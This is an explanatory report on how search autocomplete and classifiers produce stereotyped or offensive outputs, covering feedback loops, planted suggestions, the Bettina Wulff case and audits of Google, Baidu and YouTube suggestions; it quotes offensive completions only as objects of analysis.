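# Stereotyped and Offensive Outputs of Search and Classification Systems

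## What these systems do and what counts as an offensive output

Search engines and automatic classifiers sometimes produce hostile or prejudiced outputs about groups of people, such as an insult as a suggested search or an animal's name as the label on a photograph of a person. These outputs usually come from systems that learned from what people typed, wrote or photographed, and nobody instructed the systems to insult anyone.

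A well-known case concerns Google's autocomplete, which suggests whole queries as a user types. In 2013, UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality, presented a series of advertisements that placed the text of genuine Google searches from 9 March of that year over the mouths of women in portraits (UN Women, 2013). *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu et al., 2020) quotes one in which autocomplete followed "women should" with "be slaves".

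In December 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported that Google's autocomplete had suggested four questions after the words "are jews". The fourth was "are jews evil?", according to Santa Clara University. CBS News' *Google changes its anti-Semitic autocomplete suggestions* (2016) reports that Google removed that suggestion and "are women evil" but still suggested "bad" after "are Muslims", and did not explain the difference.

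### Learned systems and their vocabulary

Autocomplete is a learned system, meaning its behaviour comes largely from examples and only partly from rules a programmer wrote. It takes a prefix, the part of a query the user has typed so far, and returns a short ordered list of suggestions. A ranker takes a finished query and a collection of pages or images, and sorts the collection with the best match first. A classifier takes a single item, such as a comment or a photograph, and assigns it one or more categories from a list called the label set.

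These differences affect how each system can offend. Autocomplete can show a hostile sentence to someone who typed only its first two words. A ranker can mislead through its selection of results even when no single result is objectionable, as when nearly everyone in a page of photographs of doctors is a man. A classifier can offend by pairing a particular item with a particular label.

Engineers train these systems to improve on a measure of success called the training objective. In a common form of training, described in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, every example comes with the right answer. The procedure calculates the difference between the model's prediction and that answer, called the loss, and repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce it. Hazen and colleagues explain that designers typically want autocomplete to predict the queries a user most likely intends, and that its predictions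 are based mainly on frequent queries in the query log, the search engine's record of what users typed and clicked. Neither objective takes decency into account, so a suggestion can be cruel and still count as a good prediction.

Many classifiers produce a score, often between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a decision. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5, both go into the spam folder, but at 0.95 only the first does. People choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on which mistake does more harm. Raising it lets more spam through but reduces false positives, which are legitimate emails sent to the spam folder. A toxicity classifier scores how abusive or hateful a passage of text is, so a false positive is a harmless comment marked as abuse.

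Overall accuracy is a poor measure of rare mistakes. Google's glossary gives the example of a hypothetical subtropical city where snow falls on 25 days in a century. A model that predicts "no snow" every day is right 99.93% of the time but useless for forecasting snow. Where offensive outputs are similarly rare, a system can score very well on an ordinary accuracy test and still produce them.

Many of these systems also rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, text or image, and Google's *Embeddings* explains that the distance between two embeddings represents how similar the items are. A plain code for one of the roughly 73,000 tree species needs 73,000 positions, all zero except one, whereas an embedding might need only 12 numbers, which the model learns in training. Which items end up close together depends on the training data. According to *Understanding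 the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Caliskan and colleagues showed in 2017 that word embeddings from large public text collections reproduced biases known from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily people pair concepts.

### Stereotypes, representational harm and offence

A stereotype is a generalised trait that people attribute to members of a social group. Researchers disagree about whether the definition should include harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines stereotypes as over-generalised beliefs that reproduce harmful social hierarchies. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping as an utterance that presents members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and treats some trait as a sign of truly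 belonging to the group. The trait may be unflattering, neutral or complimentary, as in the "model minority" myth.

The wider definition matters because a check that looks only for insults will miss many offensive outputs. Hazen and colleagues give the example "girls should play [softball]", where autocomplete added the bracketed word. No word in it is rude, and there is nothing wrong with softball, but the suggestion can reinforce the idea that baseball is for boys.

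An offensive output is a suggestion, ranking or label that insults or demeans people, or that the people it describes have good reason to take that way. Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect than other people. A racial slur does this without stating any trait. Many stereotyped outputs are offensive in this sense, but most readers would find the softball suggestion innocent.

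Stereotyping and demeaning both cause representational harm, which comes from how a system portrays a group. Researchers contrast it with allocational harm, the unfair denial of a job, a loan or a home. Katzman and colleagues treat representational harm as harm to the whole group's standing, so it does not depend on whether any one person felt hurt.

Corvi and colleagues distinguish what a text-generating system does from the effects of its output, a distinction that is also useful for search suggestions. An auditor who counts hostile suggestions has measured the system's behaviour. Finding out whether those suggestions made anyone think worse of the group they target normally takes a study with human participants. Corvi and colleagues hold that one effect, the entrenchment of a harmful hierarchy, occurs at the moment the output appears, but this is a theoretical position that a count of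 outputs cannot confirm. Changes in belief are easier to test, and they may happen immediately or much later.

There is no standard definition of an unacceptable search suggestion. Hazen and colleagues use a broad one, calling a suggestion problematic if it "may be unexpectedly offensive, discriminatory, or biased", or if it may promote deceit, misinformation or other harmful content, including adult, violent and suicidal material. This covers much more than prejudice about groups, including, for example, a false claim that a business is a scam. Because the definition uses the words "may" and "unexpectedly", applying it requires a lot of personal judgment.

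Whether a search suggestion is offensive can depend on the person it names or the country where it appears. The suggestion "serial killer [person]" is defamatory about almost anybody, but it is a common and legitimate query about a convicted serial killer. The phrase "black and tan" names a layered beer drink in the United States, but in Ireland it is mainly pejorative because it recalls the brutal force that Britain sent to suppress the independence movement. A list of forbidden words, one of the tools that search engines use, would not separate the offensive uses from the acceptable ones in either case.

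Whether a search suggestion is offensive can also depend on what the user typed. In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) ran experiments with crowd workers, varying the prefix, the user's possible intention and the list of suggestions. Participants found some suggestions problematic on their own and others problematic only after a particular prefix. The suggestion "can you purchase [a gun online]" may be an example of the second kind, since the user had typed nothing about weapons. Olteanu and colleagues warn that common ways of labelling data may miss such suggestions. People also judge harm differently, and a majority vote among annotators can approve a suggestion that a small minority rightly finds hateful.

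### Four ways an offensive output arises

Equally offensive outputs can have different causes. The system may have accurately reproduced a prejudiced pattern, or made an error that affects one group more than others. The output may offend only because of its history, or users may have planted it.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* that learning algorithms are optimised to model the statistical properties of their training data. Stereotypes in the data therefore reappear in the output, and such an output is a success by the training objective. Google defended itself in similar terms in 2016. CBS News quotes the company's explanation that search results reflect content across the web, and reports its statement that autocomplete follows users' interests and search activity. Leidinger and Rogers (2024) observe in *How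 Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* that search engines used to call offensive results "organic" while patching the most egregious ones. The patching is in tension with that defence, because a company that removes an accurate prediction has accepted that it wanted more than accuracy from the feature.

It is also unclear exactly what autocomplete copies. The campaign for UN Women took the searches as evidence of widespread sexism. A suggestion based on query frequency shows that people typed the query often, at least compared with others that begin the same way, but not that they agreed with it. Someone may type a hateful question out of curiosity or after reading about it in the news. Hazen and colleagues concede that even the people who run a search engine may not know why a query is frequent. The campaign is therefore solid evidence of what Google displayed but weaker evidence of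 what the public believed. Systems can also amplify the bias they copy. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* notes that common image datasets contain gender bias and that models trained on them show more of it.

Other outputs are wrong, and wrong more often about some people than others. Katzman and colleagues cite image-tagging systems that systematically labelled female doctors as nurses, and systems that often described female snowboarders as men. These mistakes follow a stereotype. If the training labels are correct, the training objective matches what the designers want, because the loss counts "nurse" as an error when the right answer is "doctor". But if the affected group is small, the errors barely change average performance, and the designers may never notice them.

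An error can also be insulting solely because of history. When Google Photos tagged an image of Black people "gorillas", Katzman and colleagues point out, neither the image nor the tag would have been objectionable alone. The pairing is demeaning because of a long history of likening Black people to gorillas to dehumanise them. A standard training objective counts it as one wrong label, the same as mistaking a cat for a dog. The photograph contains no trace of that history, so the people who choose the labels and test the system have to supply that knowledge.

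Finally, users can deliberately plant a suggestion for a chosen prefix by submitting the same query many times, because suggestions come from the query log. Rare prefixes are the easiest targets because they have few genuine queries. Hazen and colleagues name online promotion and trolling as common scenarios. They cite Wang and colleagues (2018), who found signs of manipulation in roughly 0.5% of suggestions across 14 million common prefixes. That estimate covers businesses promoting themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often people plant hateful suggestions. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (2020) reports indications that harmful suggestions increasingly come from organisations that use bots to manipulate search engines.

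To an outside observer, a search suggestion planted by a coordinated group looks the same as one that reflects what users commonly search for. Hazen and colleagues write that even with access to the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, it is often unclear whether a derogatory suggestion about a public figure comes from a coordinated attack or from many separate users who dislike that person. A sudden jump in hostile queries is a reason for moderators to look closer, but unfavorable news coverage can produce the same jump.

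## How autocomplete learns hostile suggestions from search logs

Autocomplete draws its suggestions from the query log, so a hostile query that enough people type becomes a candidate suggestion like any other popular query. Once the search engine displays it, people who would never have typed it can click on it, and their clicks add to the query's count.

### From the query log to the screen

*Context-Sensitive Query Auto-Completion* (Bar-Yossef and Kraus, 2011) describes the design that most autocomplete systems share. Before anyone types, the operator builds a database of queries. Major search engines fill it with the most frequent queries in their logs. Smaller ones have too little traffic for this, so they use prominent phrases from the pages they search. When a user types a prefix, the system finds the stored queries that match, scores them and returns the best few. Simple systems accept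 only queries that begin with the exact prefix. More advanced ones also correct spelling or match text in the middle of a query, so "ob" can lead to "barack obama".

The standard scoring rule, which Bar-Yossef and Kraus call MostPopularCompletion, ranks each matching query by how often it appears in the log. Written as a share, the score is:

score of a query = searches for that query ÷ all logged searches that begin with the prefix

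Dividing by the total doesn't change the order, but it gives each query's past share, which the rule treats as the probability that the next user wants that query. The rule puts the most probable query first. At the time of the paper, Bing offered "amazon" and "american express" to users who had typed "am", because those were the most popular queries starting with those letters.

To be suggested, a hostile query only has to be common among queries with the same opening words. Suppose that a million searches mention a group of people, that 500 of them begin with "are" and the group's name, and that 100 of those 500 end in the same insult. The insult makes up only 0.01% of searches about the group, but 20% of searches with that prefix, which may well put it first in the list of suggestions. People with friendly or neutral interests mostly search for things like recipes or festivals, and rarely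 begin with "are".

Bar-Yossef and Kraus call a suggestion a hit if it equals the query the user was about to enter. They tested ranking by popularity on a public log of AOL searches, scoring each case 1 if the right query came first, one half if it came second, and so on down the list. After one typed character, the average score was only 0.187. They then built a ranker that also compares each candidate with the user's recent searches, so that someone who has just looked up Richard Nixon and types "am" is more likely to see "american presidents" than "amazon". This ranker scored 48% higher than popularity alone when the recent searches were relevant, but almost zero when they were irrelevant. A combination of the two methods scored on average 31.5% higher than popularity alone.

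Later rankers learn how to weigh many signals together. Engineers take past searches from the log, mark the query each user finally submitted as the right answer, and train a model to place it near the top. The signals can include the user's location and age, or a forecast of a query's popularity, such as the rise in searches for Halloween costumes every autumn. In *Session-aware query auto-completion using extreme multi-label ranking*, Yadav, Sen and colleagues (2021) also used earlier queries from the same session. They noted that models which generate completions as new text were often too slow to respond to every keystroke. These signals all help predict what a user will submit, but none of them penalises a query for being insulting.

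Google has described its own adjustments in general terms but has not published the weights. Google states on its help page that autocomplete looks for common queries that match the prefix and also considers the language, the user's location, rising interest in a topic and the user's past searches. Typing "driving test" in Ontario brings up different suggestions than in California, including the spelling "centre" instead of "center". For long queries, Google may predict only the next few words. For example, few people search for "the name of the thing at the front of a ship", but many search for "the front of a ship", so the system can supply that ending. The completed query may then be one that hardly anybody has typed before.

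After ranking the candidates, the system removes those its filters catch and displays the rest, up to a limit. Google said in 2018 that the limit was usually ten suggestions on a desktop computer and five on a phone. Only displayed queries can get clicks from the list, so a query that just misses the limit gets none.

### How a suggestion raises its own count

A hypothetical example shows how much those clicks can matter. Two completions of the same prefix start with 520 and 480 logged uses, so the first has a 52% share and appears on top. A thousand new users then type the prefix. Half of them pick from the list, and most of those choose the top completion. The other half type out one of the two queries themselves, split equally between them.

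| | First completion | Second completion |
|---|---|---|
| Logged uses at the start | 520 | 480 |
| New users who pick it from the list | 400 | 100 |
| New users who type it themselves | 250 | 250 |
| New total | 1,170 | 830 |
| New share | 58.5% | 41.5% |

The users who typed their queries themselves had no overall preference between the two. If they are typical, what people wanted did not change, yet the first completion's lead grew from 40 uses to 340. It gained the extra clicks because it started ahead, and the second completion would have gained them instead if it had started with 520 uses.

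Each new group of a thousand users adds 650 uses to one side and 350 to the other, so the share levels off at 65% instead of continuing to 100%. A search engine that counts only recent queries reaches that level faster, because the old, nearly even counts drop out. If it counted only the latest thousand users, the share would be 65% at once. Counting only the queries that people typed in full would give 770 against 730, or 51.3%, which is much closer to the even split in demand.

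The strength of this effect on a real search engine depends on how often and why people pick suggestions from the list. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* calls the process a "destructive feedback loop" and argues that users are likely to select an offensive suggestion even when it only confuses or stuns them. The log records these clicks the same way as clicks from users who approve of the suggestion. They also enter the training data for later rankers as correct predictions, so the system would appear to be improving to an engineer who measures only hits.

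### The Bettina Wulff case

Bettina Wulff was the wife of Christian Wulff, who resigned as President of Germany in February 2012. For years, a false rumour circulated that she had once been a prostitute. *Wulff vs. Google* (Lichtenberg, 2012) reports that the investigative journalist Hans Leyendecker told the broadcaster Deutsche Welle it began in 2006 among her husband's opponents in his own party. Search Engine Land's *Google Faces Autocomplete Lawsuit From Former First Lady Of Germany* cites German reports that it surfaced in 2010, just before the presidential election. Only political insiders knew of the rumour until late 2011, when a scandal over a loan to her husband drew wide attention to the couple.

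By September 2012, Google was suggesting searches that linked her to prostitution when users typed her first name and the first letter of her surname. Der Spiegel's *Google Autocomplete* (2012) suggests that politicians and journalists had made those searches common by looking for details over many months. German newspapers had apparently agreed tacitly not to mention the rumour, even to refute it. Until shortly before the lawsuit, anyone who followed the suggestions found the rumour repeated and no denial.

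According to Der Spiegel, someone who looks up Bettina Wulff for an ordinary reason sees the scandalous suggestion beside dull ones such as "dress" or "Hanover", and is most likely to click on the scandalous one. That click makes the suggestion more likely to appear for the next person. In this way, the insiders' searches spread the rumour to people who had never heard it, and those people's searches then counted as public interest in it.

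Wulff sued Google in Hamburg that September and gave the court a signed affidavit denying the story. The suit brought more publicity. In *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) write that media attention led people to search for and click on the defamatory suggestions even more often. They call this a Matthew effect, in which whatever is already popular gains the most. The suggestions were still at the top of the list on 3 October, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bettina Wulff and the trouble with fighting Google's autocomplete* (2012). The suit covered 43 suggestions, which Google deleted in January 2015 when the two sides settled, according to Wikipedia's *Judgement of the German Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete function*.

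The case fits the feedback account well, but it does not show how large the loop's effect was. Demand stayed constant in the invented example, whereas here a political scandal, a lawsuit and a forthcoming memoir all gave people new reasons to type the words themselves. Researchers would need Google's click records to separate those searches from the ones that the suggestions prompted.

### Rare prefixes, planted suggestions and news

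The number of searches needed to change a list of suggestions depends on how many other searches share the prefix. A few dozen searches have no visible effect on a popular prefix whose top completion has been logged 50,000 times. But if the top completion of a rare prefix has been logged only 12 times, 13 searches for a different completion will overtake it under the simple popularity rule. Prefixes also get rarer as the user types, since each added word rules out most of the remaining queries.

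Researchers call a topic with little or no reliable material a data void. Hazen and colleagues apply the idea both to subjects that few web pages cover and to queries that few people type. These two kinds of gap can reinforce each other. A small group can make its query the top suggestion for a rarely typed prefix, and a user who selects it may find only that group's pages, because nobody else has written about the subject in those words. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* cites a suggested query about whether the Holocaust happened, for which the top result was a neo-Nazi website.

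Some distortions of rare prefixes are accidental. For example, Bing's log contains a health insurer's name followed by "of ill", where "ill" is a common misspelling of the abbreviation for Illinois. Hazen and colleagues report that manipulators also target misspelled queries because fewer genuine searches compete with them.

People who plant suggestions on purpose usually need the searches to look independent. Miller and Record, in *Responsible epistemic technologies*, describe successful attempts in which many users on different machines searched for the same words, in some cases through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They also describe a 2013 Israeli defamation case, which the plaintiff won. To show the court how easy it was to plant a suggestion, the plaintiff's lawyers made Google suggest "takes chocolate milk" after the judge's name, and said they could as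 easily have made it "takes bribe". The demonstration is good evidence that planting was practical in 2013 for a name with modest search traffic, but much weaker evidence about a head of government's name or about defences that search engines have added since.

News coverage can prompt many people to search for an insult without any coordination. Hazen and colleagues used Google Trends, a public tool that shows the relative popularity of searches, to track searches for the American politician Maxine Waters and the commentator Tucker Carlson over 18 months in 2018 and 2019. They compared one neutral query with one derogatory query for each person. The derogatory searches typically jumped when the person was in the news, and often overtook the neutral ones when the coverage was unfavourable. Two polarising figures are too few to show how common this is, but the pattern explains how an insult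 can appear among autocomplete suggestions within days.

The ranking of suggestions depends heavily on how long a period of searches the engine counts. Suppose people search for a neutral fact about a politician 100 times a day and for an insult 10 times a day, except on two days of bad news, when the insult gets 1,000 searches each day. Over a year, the neutral query leads by 36,500 to 5,630. Over the week that includes the bad news, the insult leads by 2,050 to 700. Suggestions need a short period to keep up with events, but this also makes them more sensitive to such bursts. The insult can stay in the list until the spike falls outside the period, and clicks on it in the meantime may keep it there longer.

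### The defence that suggestions reflect real searches

In 2016 Google defended autocomplete by saying that it follows what users search for. It had made the same defence during the Wulff dispute, when a spokesman told Der Spiegel that suggestions "reflect the actual search terms of all users". On its help page, Google still describes suggestions as reflecting real searches. It adds that they "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", but concedes that people might perceive them that way. Google is therefore making two separate claims, that suggestions accurately report what users search for and that showing them says nothing about the world.

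Both have some merit. The searches did take place, and Google pointed out in its 2018 post that a shocking suggestion can come from people looking for specific, harmless content, which becomes clear from the search results. Miller and Record reject the defence overall but accept that suggestions can tell users about opinions that mainstream media underrepresent. For instance, someone might learn only from autocomplete that other people wonder whether Barack Obama is a Muslim.

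The feedback example shows the weakness of the first claim. All 1,170 searches for the leading query are real, but 400 of them came from users who picked it from a list Google showed them, so the total is a poor measure of what people would have searched for unprompted. Google also warns against comparing autocomplete with Google Trends because autocomplete does not simply show the most common queries. The company says on its help page that some predicted words and phrases also draw on word patterns from across the web.

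Autocomplete can draw suggestions from sources other than query logs. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* tested a method that takes them from the clickable text of links on web pages. On 952 test queries from the AOL log, the log-based method did better after a few characters, but the link-based method did better after two words, scoring 0.415 against 0.354 on the same kind of measure that Bar-Yossef and Kraus used. The paper did not measure whether the link-based suggestions were less offensive, and people can manipulate links too. Still, the result weakens the argument that a useful autocomplete has to repeat what previous users typed.

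Miller and Record object mainly to how suggestions affect the person searching. A user cannot type a query without seeing them, and may change the question, follow a new line of inquiry or stop because the list seems to contain the answer. Their example is a user who types "first woman in space" and sees "Ride". Sally Ride was the first American woman in space, but the Soviet cosmonaut Valentina Tereshkova flew 20 years earlier, and some users followed the suggestion to the wrong person. Miller and Record add that people often remember a claim after forgetting where they saw it, so a user may later recall a suggestion they dismissed as something they had read.

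The evidence for that last effect comes from general psychology, not from experiments on autocomplete. There is more direct evidence that suggestions affect what people search for. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* cites an analysis by the economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, who found about 10% fewer searches asking whether Jews are evil in the 12 months after Google removed that suggestion than in the 12 months before. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as the heavy news coverage around the removal. If the whole drop came from the removal, about nine in ten of these searches still happened without the prompt, so the suggestion seems to have added to interest that mostly existed already.

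Even if autocomplete predicted queries perfectly, its designers would still have to decide which predictions to show. If 20% of the people who type a prefix want a certain query, suggesting it also shows it to the other 80%. This is harmless when the suggestion is "amazon", but when it is a slur or an accusation, those users see something they did not ask for, and some of them may belong to the group it insults.

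Miller and Record illustrate this argument with a finding that American parents were twice as likely to ask Google whether a daughter was overweight as to ask it about a son, although boys were 9% more likely to be overweight. For a father who already has that worry, "overweight" is a helpful completion of "is my daughter". But the system makes nearly the same suggestion to every parent who types those words, and may give the idea to parents who never had it. Tailoring suggestions to a user's history reduces this problem only a little, because Google cannot know what a particular child weighs.

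Miller and Record consider the objection that removing suggestions amounts to censorship. They reply that the search results stay the same and that anyone can still type the full query, so the search engine withholds only a prompt the user didn't request. They concede that users may mistake a filtered list for a complete one. They hold the search company mostly responsible, since a single user's search usually has a tiny effect and only the company can change the system. Participants in an interview study described in Information Matters' *Users Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) also largely held platforms responsible for inappropriate suggestions, and expected more moderation from search engines than from social media.

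Readers may take a suggestion that pairs a name with "fraud" as a hint that the two are connected, even though the phrase is not a sentence and grammatically asserts nothing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that such a pairing can falsely imply a factual link, as Search Engine Land's *Germany Says Google Must Block Libelous Words Added With Autocomplete Function* reports. In its 2018 post, Google also calls an inappropriate prediction a problem even when the reason behind it is innocent.

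### Google's 2026 search box

In the same 2018 post, Google explained why it prefers the word "predictions" to "suggestions". The company wrote that autocomplete was there to help people finish a search they already intended, not to propose new kinds of search. That distinction supported the older defence, because a company whose tool only completes other people's searches has less responsibility for their content.

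In May 2026, Google moved away from its 2018 position on what autocomplete was for. *A new era for AI Search* announced a redesigned search box with "AI-powered suggestions that go beyond autocomplete", which anticipate what users intend and help them formulate their questions. Helping users formulate questions is close to a purpose that Google had ruled out for autocomplete. The company began introducing the box that day in every country and language where it offers AI Mode, its conversational form of search.

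The announcement does not explain where these suggestions come from. "AI-powered" could mean that a language model writes a new question for each user, or that it selects and rewords questions from the query log. If the model writes the question, it may be one that no earlier user typed, and Google could not defend it as a reflection of real searches. The wording would come from patterns learned in training, which can include the same stereotypes. If the model selects from the log, feedback and planted queries could remain problems under the new ranker.

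Google has also published little about the safeguards. The announcement mentions no filters or content rules for the new suggestions. The autocomplete help page bans hateful and harassing predictions, among others, but does not say whether the same rules cover AI-generated suggestions. At the launch, Engadget's *Google shoves more AI into Search* noted that Google had not said whether users could turn off the new AI features.

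## How researchers audit autocomplete for stereotypes

Researchers outside a search company usually cannot read its query log or code, so they study autocomplete by typing prefixes and recording the suggestions. Such an audit can show which groups attract hostile suggestions and on which search engines, but it is much less useful for explaining why.

### The template audit

Most audits of autocomplete use a template, which is a prefix with a gap for the name of a group, such as "why are [group] so". The auditor draws up a list of groups, such as nationalities, religions and age groups. A script puts each name into the gap, sends the prefix to the search engine and saves every suggestion. People or a program then code each suggestion by topic, such as appearance or crime, and by sentiment, as positive, neutral or negative. Finally, the auditor compares the results across groups and search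 engines. Only the group's name changes from one prefix to the next, so a large difference between two groups' suggestions probably comes from what people search for about those groups or from how the engine treats their names.

The method goes back to Baker and Potts (2013), in *Why do white people have thin lips?* They typed combinations of question words and group names into Google, such as "why are blacks", and collected 2,690 suggested questions, which they sorted by the quality each one mentioned. Google suggested questions about the appearance or behaviour of Muslims and Jewish people, and about the sexual attitudes of white people. The questions covered 12 social groups, according to *In the press*, a summary from CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University. Questions about male, black and gay people contained the most negative stereotypes.

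Baker and Potts worried about the effect of such questions on younger or uncritical users, and on people who already hold a stereotype and may feel that Google has confirmed it. They did not argue that people automatically believe the questions they read. According to Cision's *Don't be Evil?*, a press release about the study, users at the time had no way to object to a suggestion. Baker and Potts wanted Google to let people flag offensive suggestions and to remove those that drew enough complaints.

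The wording of the template affects the result. "Why are [group] so" calls for an adjective, and people are more likely to ask why about something that annoys or puzzles them than about something they take for granted, so some negative completions will appear for almost any group. Comparing groups under the same template and using several templates both reduce this problem. In their 2024 work on language models, Leidinger and Rogers used 12 openings modelled on those of Baker and Potts, from "why do" to "where should".

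Auditors can also enter queries that name no group and check whether the completions add one. *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess* (2022) describes a test in which researchers entered product names into the search boxes of Amazon and Target and counted how often the completions added a gender. One shopping site completed "cars for" as "cars for boys". This method reveals stereotypes that auditors would miss if they only entered a list of group names.

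### Which groups the search engines protect

Leidinger and Rogers (2023) made the most detailed comparison of Western search engines in *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* They entered queries of the form "why are [group] so" into Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, which advertises its privacy. Leidinger dates the searches to 2022 in *How safe are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?*

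Leidinger and Rogers took their groups from lists that earlier researchers had compiled to test language models. They removed colloquial names and sorted the rest into eight categories, following the list of protected groups in Google's content policy: age, gender, lifestyle, nationality, peoples and ethnicities, politics, religion, and sexual orientation. The 2024 version of the list has 171 groups, including 49 peoples and ethnicities and 47 nationalities but only nine age groups and eight political ones.

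Age and gender were among the categories that all three engines protected least. The engines suppressed far more suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups, and peoples and ethnicities. Where the engines suppressed little, Leidinger and Rogers found suggestions with negative sentiment and derogatory stereotypes. This pattern does not match Google's published policy well. The 2018 version that the researchers quote names age and gender identity among the protected characteristics, but not political views.

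*How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?* (2023), a set of slides by Leidinger and Rogers, gives examples of how the engines also differed. Google suppressed the most suggestions but still completed "why are women so" with "sensitive" and "controlling". DuckDuckGo often returned no suggestions at all for the protected categories, but suggested "shallow" and "self-absorbed" for men. Yahoo suggested stereotypes in most categories, including an old one about Jews and money.

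Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, collected about 2,000 stereotypes on 274 groups from the same three engines, and most of the offensive ones also came from Yahoo. They discarded neutral suggestions, so their data cannot be used to calculate what share of all suggestions were stereotypes. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* also found that Yahoo produced the most inappropriate suggestions, by a wide margin.

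Leidinger told Hendrix and Rand (2023), in *Choosing Our Words Carefully*, that Google's protection of nationalities surprised her. She remembered Google completing "why are Americans so" only with "friendly", and offering "tall" and "smart" for Germans. She thought it offered nothing for Italians or British people, but women and men both drew many negative stereotypes. Leidinger called this a "hierarchy of concern" and said that it did not follow the distribution of power in society, since Google was not generally stricter about stereotypes of marginalised groups. She did not think shielding Italians was necessarily wrong, but she objected that Google had not explained why it did so while leaving women exposed.

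Hendrix and Rand asked whether gender was harder to moderate. Leidinger agreed that unequal power between the sexes makes it harder to decide what to remove. Gender may also be harder to moderate because the words "women" and "men" appear in an enormous number of harmless searches, for shoes, haircuts and health advice. Blocking those words would deprive users of many more useful suggestions than blocking "why are Italians so". But that would not excuse a search engine for failing to block the specific template "why are women so", which is short and well known to researchers.

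The gap matters if such suggestions change how people treat one another. Leidinger mentioned a psychological experiment in which people who had read stereotypical autocompletions rated applicants of particular genders as more or less suitable. Roy and Ayalon (2020) warned in *Age and Gender Stereotypes Reflected in Google's Autocomplete Function* that Google's suggestions might spread harmful stereotypes about older adults.

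In 2013, Baker and Potts found that male, black and gay people got the most negative suggestions. These results suggest that by 2022 Google was heavily suppressing suggestions about ethnicity and sexual orientation, but doing so much less for gender. The two audits used different templates and lists, so the comparison is rough.

Rogers (2023), in *Algorithmic probing*, reran searches that journalists and researchers had once reported as offensive. He found that Google now heavily moderated suggestions about religion, ethnicity and sexuality, with some gaps, but did not moderate stereotypes about old age or about men's and women's professions. It also moderated more in English than in southern European and Balkan languages. Rerunning the same searches is a good way to check whether Google fixed the known cases, but it probably makes the protection look better than it is, because Google is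 most likely to have fixed searches that appeared in the newspapers.

### Google and Baidu

In *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024) applied the same template to Chinese-language search. In November 2023, they collected suggestions for 146 groups from Google in English and from Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, in Chinese. They left out groups with no direct Chinese equivalent, such as "frat boys". Three bilingual students checked the translations, and a linguist helped with the contentious terms.

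Baidu's suggestions depended heavily on phrasing. Liu and colleagues wrote a formal and a conversational version of the same question, which returned 1,179 and 1,176 suggestions respectively. The two lists shared 579 suggestions, so about half of each list changed with the wording even though the meaning stayed the same. For Google they used a single English wording, as most template audits do, and a second wording might have changed those results too. Baidu returned the same suggestions to internet addresses in China, Italy and Singapore.

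Google returned an empty list far more often than Baidu. It offered no suggestions for any of the seven sexual orientation groups, and some for only 9 of the 30 peoples and about half of the 47 nationalities. Baidu offered suggestions for every nationality and for all but two of the sexual orientation groups.

Liu and colleagues classed 389 of Google's 734 suggestions (53%) and 685 of Baidu's 1,659 (41%) as inconsistent with the prefix because they did not complete it. For example, "why are schoolgirls so" led to "why are teenagers so depressed", which is about a different group, and to a question about the number of female students at American universities. On Baidu, every suggestion about sexual orientation was inconsistent. A prefix about bisexual people, for instance, produced "Why can't we talk about bisexuality?"

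Liu and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to classify each remaining question as positive, neutral or negative. On both engines, more than half of the questions were negative in every category that had any questions, except for nationalities on Google. The share of negative questions was highest for age and gender, the two categories that Leidinger and Rogers had found least protected. It was higher on Baidu than on Google in most categories.

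"Negative" covers a wide range of completions. Google's completions for millennials included "hard to work with", which is a complaint, but also "lonely" and "poor", which someone might type out of sympathy. The measure also misses flattering stereotypes, such as the idea that Asian people are good at mathematics.

A percentage of negative suggestions can also make a heavily filtered engine look bad. Suppose one engine shows 100 suggestions, including 50 negative ones, and another shows 20, including 12 negative ones. The second engine has the higher rate, 60% against 50%, but its users see 12 negative suggestions instead of 50. Auditors therefore need to report the number of negative suggestions and the number of empty lists as well as the rate.

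Google's protection varied even between closely related groups. "Asian kids" returned no suggestions, but "Asian parents" was among the groups with the most, including "strict" and "controlling". If a filter caused the difference, it probably checked for particular names or phrases, since a rule for the whole category would have covered both.

### Racial stereotypes on YouTube

YouTube, Google's video platform, has its own autocomplete, which draws at least partly on what users watch. In *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2024) audited it for stereotypes of four racial groups in the United States. They combined 12 terms for each group, such as "Black person" and "Black girls", with seven sentence patterns, such as "does a" and "should a", to make 84 prefixes per group.

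The researchers collected suggestions three times in July and August 2023, through connections that appeared to come from five states. Their script opened a new private browser window for each prefix so earlier searches could not influence the list. Between 87% and 97% of suggestions were consistent between New Jersey and each other state, so location mattered little. The pooled data held 534 suggestions, but many used "black" or "white" as an ordinary colour word and others were repeats. The researchers removed both kinds, which left 241 suggestions.

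| Group | Prefixes with no relevant suggestion, out of 84 | Different suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| White | 48 | 99 |
| Black | 49 | 95 |
| Asian | 67 | 37 |
| Hispanic | 77 | 10 |

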